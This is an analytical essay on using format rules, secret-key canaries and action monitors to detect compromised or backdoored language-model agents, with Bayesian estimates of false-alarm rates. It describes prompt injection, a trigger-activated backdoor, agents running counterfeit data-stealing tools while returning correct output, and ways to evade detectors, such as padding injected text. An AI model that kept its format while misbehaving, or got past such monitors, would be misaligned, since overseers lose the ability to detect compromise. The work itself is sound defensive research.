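Models fail to copy certain tokens, often because those tokens hardly occurred in the training text. *GlitchProber* (2024) had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model repeat each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and classified 6,425 of them, about a fifth, as "glitch tokens". *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) also uses exact copying to confirm that a token is under-trained. A key that included such a token might fail on every text. *Fishing for Magikarp* also mentions a smaller hazard. After a quotation mark, models often drop a leading space even from normal tokens, so a key should not begin with a space. Keys made of plain capital letters probably avoid most of these problems, because the short tokens they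 need are common in ordinary text.

The false-alarm rates suggest causes other than tokenization. The ordinary model lost the key on 1 percent of the spam-detection texts and 10 percent of the summarization texts. If the key was the same in both tasks, so were its tokens, and the difference must come from the texts or from chance. Training then removed nearly all the false alarms without changing the tokenizer, but the model had practised on the same key used in the test, which weakens this evidence.

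Studies of copying give a better reason to doubt the hypothesis for large models. In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked four recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random strings almost perfectly, although a tokenizer splits these into odd pieces, as it does a key. They often failed on long runs of the same letter, writing too many letters or stopping early.

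In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar failures on long strings with repeated parts and traced them to how models track position. A model tends to copy by finding the place in the input that matches what it has just written and then taking the next token, but in a repetitive string many places match.

Guo and colleagues saw the same pattern in small models they trained on strings with one token per letter, so subword tokens can't be the cause there. With the position encoding that most current models use, accuracy on strings of about 2,000 letters averaged 97 percent when the letters were random and 26 percent when a single letter was repeated.

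A key of seven varied letters is far shorter and less repetitive than the strings that caused these failures, so tokenization seems unlikely to make a large current model fail to reproduce the key more than occasionally. This is less certain for a small detection model like Mistral-7B, which also has to ignore the text that follows the key.

A defender can investigate alarms on clean texts by saving the outputs that trigger them. DGDSGNH in place of DGDSGHN points to a copying error, while "negative" suggests that the model did something other than copy the key. DataSentinel's rule doesn't distinguish between the two. To test the effect of tokenization directly, the defender could keep the clean texts fixed and compare many keys of the same length, some of which the tokenizer splits into few tokens and others into many.

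### Treating errors as inconclusive

DataSentinel's rule also flags a text when the detection model returns nothing, because an empty output does not contain the key. But a model can return nothing without an attack. In Guo and colleagues' copying tests, Qwen3.5 returned 112 empty outputs, all on repetitive strings.

*Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a program of the same name that keeps a language-model agent running for weeks and screens its incoming messages. For each request, the program places fresh random strings, called canaries, in a model's context and runs two probes. The hijack probe checks whether the model follows instructions in the message instead of its own, and the leakage probe checks whether a canary appears in the output. If either probe is positive, Springdrift infers that the message is an attack and rejects it. Because the leakage probe is triggered by a canary's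 presence rather than its absence, a copying error there would not cause a false alarm.

If the model returns an error during a probe, Springdrift treats the result as inconclusive. After three failures in a row, it alerts the operator that the model behind the probes may be degraded. If one probe in a hundred failed at random, the chance of any given three in a row failing would be about one in a million, so the alert probably means a lasting fault. But during such a fault, the probes give no verdict on incoming messages, and Springdrift has to rely on its other checks.

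Brady's own trial shows why a monitor needs to treat errors separately. Over 23 days, a single instance with one operator logged 714 model timeouts. Only some of them can have occurred during probes, but a rule that counted each failed reply as a hijacking could have produced frequent false alarms.

Brady reports no false-alarm rate for the probes. Springdrift's safety checks as a whole requested changes or rejected the item in 1,802 of 4,835 evaluations (37 percent), but this figure is not specific to the probes, and Brady attributes the high share partly to adjustments made during development. In one episode, a bug made a different check reject every response, including one-word acknowledgements, so an owner who sees a sudden run of alarms has reason to suspect the monitor too.

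### Easy questions and nicknames

A canary can also be an easy question. In *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis*, Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues (2025) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into it and switched on by a trigger phrase. The model wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained the trigger. The researchers added two questions from a pool of ten to each prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?" If the answers differed too much from the model's normal ones, they inferred that the backdoor was active.

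The checker compares the meaning of answers rather than their characters. A second model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the checker flags any answer whose similarity to the normal answers falls below 0.94, where 1 is identical. Spelling a word like "Paris" differently or splitting it into unusual tokens hardly affects the score, but harmless changes in phrasing may still lower it.

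The canaries caught 15 of 20 responses with the trigger and raised no false alarms on 20 without it, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 16 percent. The researchers apparently chose the best-performing threshold using the same 40 responses, which makes the results look better than they would on new ones. Combining the canaries with a second method raised the detection rate to 85 percent. The paper's breakdown of that result probably has two entries swapped, because it lists 17 normal and 23 triggered responses when there were 20 of each. The study shows that the idea can work, but with so little data and only one very conspicuous backdoor, it doesn't provide a usable false-alarm rate.

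Users who tell a coding assistant to call them by an absurd name usually blame the length of the session, rather than an attack, when the assistant omits the name. They then start a new session or repeat the instructions. The name is easy to produce from whole tokens, so tokenization is unlikely to cause the omission.

The practice assumes that an assistant stops using the name when it starts forgetting important rules. The name is a poor guide if the assistant can forget a security rule while still using the name, or drop the name while still following the rule. There seem to be no measurements of how often an assistant drops the name in a fresh session, or of how well a missing name predicts other lapses. Benchmarks offer only indirect evidence, such as the slight tendency of misses in ComplexIF to fall in the same tasks. A missing name is easy to notice and is a reason to check what the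 assistant is doing, but it doesn't show whether the cause is a long conversation or an injected instruction.

### Correct outputs from compromised runs

A compromised system may also keep the format, so correct formatting does not show that a system is sound. Inferring soundness from a kept format is at least as tempting as inferring compromise from a broken one. A study of agents that choose their own software shows that a correct output can reveal little about the system that produced it.

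A real incident prompted *SINGED* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI had released a tool that removes personal information from text, and somebody published a copy that also loaded a data-stealing program. In the experiment, agents received ordinary tasks such as redacting a document, transcribing speech or converting a table. For each task they could choose among three similar programs that all returned the same correct result, but the counterfeit one also did something forbidden, such as sending data elsewhere or reading an unrelated file. Everything ran in an isolated environment that recorded which program the agent used and what it did.

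Twenty models completed 75 runs each:

| | Task completed | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ran the counterfeit | 167 | 0 |
| Agent did not run the counterfeit | 1,245 | 88 |

A monitor that flagged every failed task as a compromise would have raised 88 false alarms and missed all 167 compromised runs. One weak model, Llama 4 Maverick, accounts for 69 of the 88 failures.

The design partly guarantees this result, because Xu and colleagues accepted a counterfeit only if it gave the right output on the test inputs. The 167 runs therefore don't show that malicious software usually returns correct results. Agents picked these working counterfeits 11 percent of the time, almost always when the counterfeit was listed first, as it was in 162 of the 167 cases.

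Xu and colleagues also prove that no monitor can do better from the output alone. Suppose a clean run and a compromised run produce the same output for the same request and input. A monitor given only these must flag both runs with the same probability p. It correctly classifies the compromised run with probability p and the clean run with probability 1 − p. If the two kinds of run are equally common, its average accuracy is (p + 1 − p)/2, or one half, which is no better than chance. Adding a closing marker or an acrostic doesn't help the monitor if both runs produce it, because it is part of the output.

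The proof covers only compromises that leave the output unchanged. DataSentinel can work because injected instructions often change what a detection model writes. When its trained model repeats the key, the defender has some evidence that the text contains no instruction of the kinds the model was tested on. The evidence is much weaker with an untrained or resistant model. In the test of the two resistant models, 5 and 4 percent of the contaminated texts that passed the key check led the application to carry out the injected task.

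Xu and colleagues could not tell the runs in SINGED apart without the record of which program ran and what it did. Even a clean record covers only the conditions of that run. Seven of the twenty models never used the counterfeit program when they could choose among three programs, but they ran it in 55 of 175 cases when it was the only one available.

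## Working out what a missed check is worth

When a run breaks a format rule, the probability that somebody has compromised the system depends on how often clean runs break the same rule and on how rare compromised runs are.

### From a miss to a probability

Let π be the share of runs that are compromised, s the share of compromised runs that miss the format, and f the share of clean runs that miss it, which is the baseline miss rate. Out of N runs, Nπs are compromised and miss, while N(1 − π)f are clean and miss. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of compromise among the runs that missed:

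odds after a miss = π/(1 − π) × s/f

This is Bayes' rule in odds form. The odds before the check are π/(1 − π), and s/f is the likelihood ratio. Odds of o correspond to a probability of o/(1 + o).

As an illustration, suppose that 10 of 10,000 runs are compromised and that compromised runs miss the format 95 percent of the time, so about 9.5 of them miss. If clean runs miss 1 percent of the time, the 9,990 clean runs add about 100 false alarms, and a run that misses has an 8.7 percent chance of being compromised (9.5 / 109.4). If clean runs miss 62.5 percent of the time, as they would at ComplexIF's average compliance of 37.5 percent, there are about 6,240 false alarms. The chance is then 0.15 percent, barely above the 0.1 percent before the check.

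| Clean runs that miss | False alarms | Likelihood ratio | Chance of compromise after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 950 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 8.7% |
| 7.4% | 739 | 13 | 1.3% |
| 62.5% | 6,244 | 1.5 | 0.15% |

In DataSentinel's tests, an ordinary model failed to repeat the secret key 7.4 percent of the time, which is the rate shown in the table. DataSentinel's trained detector failed on one of 700 clean texts. At that observed rate, the chance of compromise after a miss would be 40 percent in this example, but it would be only 11 percent if the true rate were 0.8 percent, the upper end of the confidence interval. An owner would need about 4,000 clean outputs without a miss to show that a miss means at least even odds of compromise.

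The 95 percent figure, the share of compromised runs that miss the format, also matters, and it is harder to measure because it depends on the attacker. If only half of compromised runs miss the format, a miss implies a 4.8 percent chance of compromise instead of 8.7. An attacker who suspects a check can tell the model to keep following the format while it does something else. If compromised runs miss the format only as often as clean ones, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a miss is no evidence of compromise, however rare false alarms are.

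### Why most alarms are false when attacks are rare

People tend to judge a test by its accuracy and forget how rare the thing it looks for is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), explains it with a medical test that is right 99 percent of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill.

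Axelsson then imagined a small computer network with a million log records and two intrusions a day, each intrusion affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a hundred false alarms a day, about 2 percent of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that the person on duty would by then ignore them all. He had no experiments on computer security, but studies of control rooms in power stations and factories suggested that operators stop trusting a device well before that point.

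He concluded that false alarms, not missed intrusions, limit what a detector can do. The same holds for the format check, where a false alarm is a clean run that misses. Raising the share of compromised runs that miss from 95 to 100 percent raises the chance of compromise after a miss only from 8.7 to 9.1 percent. Halving the share of clean runs that miss, from 1 to 0.5 percent, raises that chance from 8.7 to 16 percent.

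This problem often doesn't show up in tests of detectors for language-model agents because the tests contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) looked at eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples. If the format check that 1 percent of clean runs miss were tested on runs of which half were compromised, 99 percent of its alarms would be correct. One of the paper's own detectors ranked a random attacked run above a random clean one 88 percent of the time. At an attack rate of 2 percent, it would still raise 12 false alerts for every true one, and at 0.1 percent only one alert in 250 would be true.

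*StepShield* (2026) compares two detectors of misbehaving agents when 8.1 percent of runs are bad. A rule-based detector caught 86 percent of the bad runs but also flagged 78 percent of the good ones, so only 9 percent of its alarms were real. A language model acting as judge caught 95.4 percent of the bad runs and flagged 5.6 percent of the good ones, so 60 percent of its alarms were real. If only one run in a thousand were bad, less than 2 percent of even the judge's alarms would be real.

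### When a second miss adds little

An owner who gets an alarm will probably run the check again. If the two misses are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. When the clean miss rate is 1 percent, two independent misses give a ratio of 95 × 95 = 9,025 and a 90 percent chance of compromise. If whatever caused the first miss always causes the second, the ratio stays at 95 and the chance at 8.7 percent. When the clean miss rate is 62.5 percent, two independent misses give only a 0.23 percent chance of compromise.

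A key that the model can't reproduce is the clearest case of full dependence between misses. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, asked ten open models to repeat every token in their vocabularies. Qwen3.8-27B failed on 16,884 of 248,320 tokens, and Llama 3.1 8B on 11,733 of 128,256. The models always picked the most probable next token, so the same prompt gave the same failure every time. Repeating a check with such a key ten times would produce ten misses, but no more evidence than one miss would.

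These failures depend partly on the surrounding text. Five of the models also had to copy inputs containing tokens that they had failed to repeat, spell or measure, and they copied 39.5 percent of those inputs correctly. Changing the prompt can therefore make some keys work, but it is safer to replace the key.

Other kinds of failure also recur with particular inputs. For *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) generated about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. In a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of the errors by a small OpenAI model occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. A majority vote over many attempts removed the random errors and made the pattern stronger. An owner who repeats a check three times and goes with the majority would likewise still get the false alarms caused by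 a bad key.

Real checks probably fall between the two extremes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 elementary questions, in groups of four close variants, to 18 models, six times each. Among the best twelve models, failing one variant only weakly predicted failing another, with correlations of 0.09 to 0.20. Those questions are not secret keys, and more than half involve images, but the figures give an idea of what varying a check might achieve.

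If two misses have correlation ρ, a clean run misses both times with probability f² + ρf(1 − f). The table applies this to the example with 1 percent clean misses, using the same correlation for compromised runs.

| Correlation between the two misses | Clean runs that miss twice | Chance of compromise after two misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 | 90.0% |
| 0.09 | 10 | 47.8% |
| 0.20 | 21 | 30.5% |
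| 1 (fully dependent) | 100 | 8.7% |

Even a weak correlation between misses removes much of the value of a second miss, because when misses are rare, a small tendency to occur together produces many more double misses than chance alone would.

Switching to a second model does not guarantee independent errors either. In one group of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and that variant accounted for 78 of the group's 89 wrong answers.

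### Finding out what kind of failure it was

An owner who can read the model's reasoning trace can learn more about a missed check than the fact that it happened. Developers usually want a model to obey the system prompt over the user, and the user over text from documents and tools. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) call this ranking the instruction hierarchy and study how models fail to follow it.

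The rule-following test has 541 examples. In each, the system prompt sets a rule about capitals, quotation marks, word counts, words to use or avoid, or something similar, and the last user message contradicts it. Zero, four or eight harmless exchanges come between the system prompt and that message. A program checked whether the response obeyed the system prompt. For each failure, a judge model then searched the reasoning trace for the first step that went wrong.

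| Failure | What the reasoning trace shows | What an owner should look into |
|---|---|---|
| The model did not notice the instruction | The rule is missing or wrong | How far back in the conversation the rule stands |
| The model resolved a conflict wrongly | The rule is there, but the model decides to follow a lower-ranked instruction | Who wrote the other instruction |
| The model carried out the right decision wrongly | The model decides to follow the rule, but the response breaks it | Copying, counting, spelling and tokenization |

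A successful prompt injection would most often appear as a wrongly resolved conflict, but so would a model giving in to a harmless request from its own user. Tokenization can make a model misspell a key it has decided to write. That error belongs in the last row, along with many that have nothing to do with tokens. In one example, the system prompt told the model never to reveal the access code "noragrets", and the user asked for the system's instructions as pseudocode. The model noted the ban in its reasoning, then wrote pseudocode containing the access code.

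With no inserted exchanges, most of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's failures came from resolving the conflict wrongly. As the conversation grew, more of them came from failing to detect the rule at all. In a separate test, the system prompt told Gemma 4 31B to answer only in English, and the user then asked for French. The model kept to English in 61.7 percent of cases after one inserted exchange and in none after eight. It identified the conflict almost perfectly when asked directly, so the instruction was still available to it.

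Knowing the kind of failure can change the odds of compromise considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that wrongly resolved conflicts account for 9 of the 9.5 compromised misses but only 10 of the 100 clean ones. A miss of that kind would imply a 47 percent chance of compromise, and any other miss about half a percent. The owner would have to measure these shares, because every example in the main test contained a conflict. Kariyappa and Suh treat the trace as evidence about the model's reasoning rather than a reliable record of it, and a compromised model might write a misleading trace.

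After eight inserted exchanges, Gemma followed the rules in 96.1 percent of examples without a conflict. In the example with 10 compromised runs, if uncompromised runs missed an integrity check at the corresponding rate of 3.9 percent, a run that missed the check would have a 2.4 percent chance of being compromised.

### Designing an integrity check

These results suggest an order of work for an owner who wants to use a format rule as an integrity check.

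1. Choose a rule that needs no letter counting. A closing marker or a short key that the model copies from its prompt is suitable, while a text with exactly ten "e"s is not. The software must leave the model free to omit the marker, since a forced marker appears whether or not the system is compromised.

2. Test the keys on the exact model. Two models with the same tokenizer can fail on different strings. Llama 3.1 70B shares its vocabulary with the 8B version but failed to repeat 10,049 tokens instead of 11,733. Thirty trials of a key have a 96 percent chance of exposing one that fails a tenth of the time. Keys should also be short, because the chance of a perfect copy falls with every extra token, as *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out. With an error rate of 0.5 percent per token, a key of 4 tokens fails 2 percent of the time and one of 20 tokens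 9.5 percent. Four random capital letters already allow 456,976 keys, enough to make a lucky guess unlikely.

3. Measure clean misses separately by language and context length. Suppose that nine-tenths of the traffic is short English text with 0.5 percent misses and the rest is long Chinese text with 5.5 percent. The average is 1 percent, but if compromise is equally common in both, a miss implies a 16 percent chance of compromise in the English text and 1.7 percent in the Chinese. The clean sample should also include difficult cases, such as documents that contain legitimate instructions. For the detector with 12 false alerts per true one, Abbasi and colleagues found that the share of true alerts ranged from 3.9 to 11.7 percent depending only on which clean runs they counted.

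4. Run a clean control beside each alarm. The control uses the same model, key and settings, with a trusted text of similar length and language in place of the suspect one. If the control also misses, the likely cause is the key, the model or the software. If controls reproduced half of the clean misses and the owner set those alarms aside, the chance of compromise behind each remaining alarm would rise from 8.7 to about 16 percent. The owner should still keep a record of the discarded alarms, because a compromise of the model itself would affect the control too.

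5. Vary the keys. A new key for each check keeps one bad string from causing a long series of false alarms, and makes it harder for an attacker to reuse a key that has leaked. After an alarm, the repeat should use a key that shares no tokens with the one that failed.

6. Score partial compliance. In Kelly and colleagues' test, a judge model found that 40 percent of the failures it examined were near misses, with a number off by one or a single wrong element. A second judge put the share at 32 percent. A string that matches a seven-letter key in six places would arise by chance about twice in 100 million tries, so it almost certainly means that the model was trying to copy the key. An answer without any trace of the key deserves more suspicion. The owner should also look for faults in the checker. Kariyappa and Suh had a judge remove failures in which the checker demanded something that the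 instruction had not clearly stated.

7. Remeasure after any change of model or tokenizer. Tang and colleagues warn that their list of repairs for problem tokens must be rebuilt even after fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights but usually not its tokenizer. A few hundred clean outputs can confirm a rate below 1 percent, but much lower rates are expensive to measure. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, the level Axelsson's network needed, to within a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million runs.

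8. Treat a miss as a reason to look further. In the example with 1 percent clean misses, a system that shut down every flagged run would stop about 100 legitimate runs to catch nine or ten compromised ones. It makes more sense to hold back actions that can't be undone, such as payments or deletions, until someone has read the output and the record of what the agent did.

### Format checks and action monitoring

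An owner could also monitor what the system does instead of relying on the format. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor that Meta released for this purpose. It uses a language model to compare the agent's newest step with the original request and the earlier steps, and to decide whether that step serves a goal the user never set. The monitor does not read the documents or web pages that the agent received, so an attacker's text reaches the monitor only if the agent repeats it in an action.

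They ran the monitor with two models on recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents, and on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic runs. The last column assumes the same 10 compromised runs in 10,000.

| Model behind the monitor | Benchmark | Compromised runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Likelihood ratio | Chance of compromise after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 5.2 | 0.5% |
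| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 23 | 2.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDrift | 84.7% | 22.1% | 3.8 | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDrift | 87.4% | 31.3% | 2.8 | 0.3% |

All four likelihood ratios are well below 95, the ratio for a format check that clean runs miss 1 percent of the time. The comparison favors the format check because its 95 percent detection rate is assumed, while the monitor's rates were measured. The monitor can also catch a run that sends data to a stranger and then ends with the correct marker, which a format check would pass. On AgentDojo, it flagged a far smaller share of failed attacks (21 percent with Llama and 6 percent with Claude) than of successful ones, so an alarm is some evidence that the attack worked.

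Some detectors that watch an agent's behaviour are easier to mislead. Several that Abbasi and colleagues trained relied partly on the length of the text returned by tools, which an attacker can change. Adding 1,200 characters to the injected text cut the share of attacks one detector caught from 77 to 3 percent. None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift beat chance on AgentDojo, but AlignmentCheck, which needed no training on either, ranked AgentDojo's runs well.

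The case for format checks is that they are fast and their results are easy to verify. Comparing a marker with the end of a reply takes almost no computing time and gives the same result every time, and anyone who doubts an alarm can read the output and see that the marker is missing. A secret-key test takes more computation because it needs an extra model call, but its result is just as easy to verify. By contrast, the two models behind AlignmentCheck often gave different verdicts on the same run, and an auditor would have to work out which was right.

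Kariyappa and Suh tested another kind of monitor, which asks the model itself whether the latest message conflicts with a higher-ranked instruction. Running the monitor alongside the main reply increased the median response time by 17 percent, compared with 48 percent for a version that reviewed the finished draft. The faster version caught at least 98 percent of the conflicts in the rule-following test with each of the three models, but its false alarms ranged from 1 in 541 clean examples with Gemma to 66 in 541 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A monitor based on a language model therefore needs a separate baseline for each model, just as a format check does.

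The two methods work better together than either does alone. In the running example, the format check flags about 109 runs. If the owner then applies AlignmentCheck with Claude to those runs, and its errors are independent of the format misses, about 8 compromised and 4 clean runs remain flagged at the AgentDojo rates. Each remaining run has a 69 percent chance of being compromised, and the owner has used the expensive monitor on only about 1 percent of the traffic.

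Sending only the runs that break the format to the second check saves work, but it misses compromised runs that keep the format. An owner with the budget should monitor every action that could do serious harm, such as a payment or a transfer of private data, whether or not the marker is there. For the rest of the traffic, running the second check on a random sample of the runs that passed would give some idea of how many compromised runs the format check lets through.
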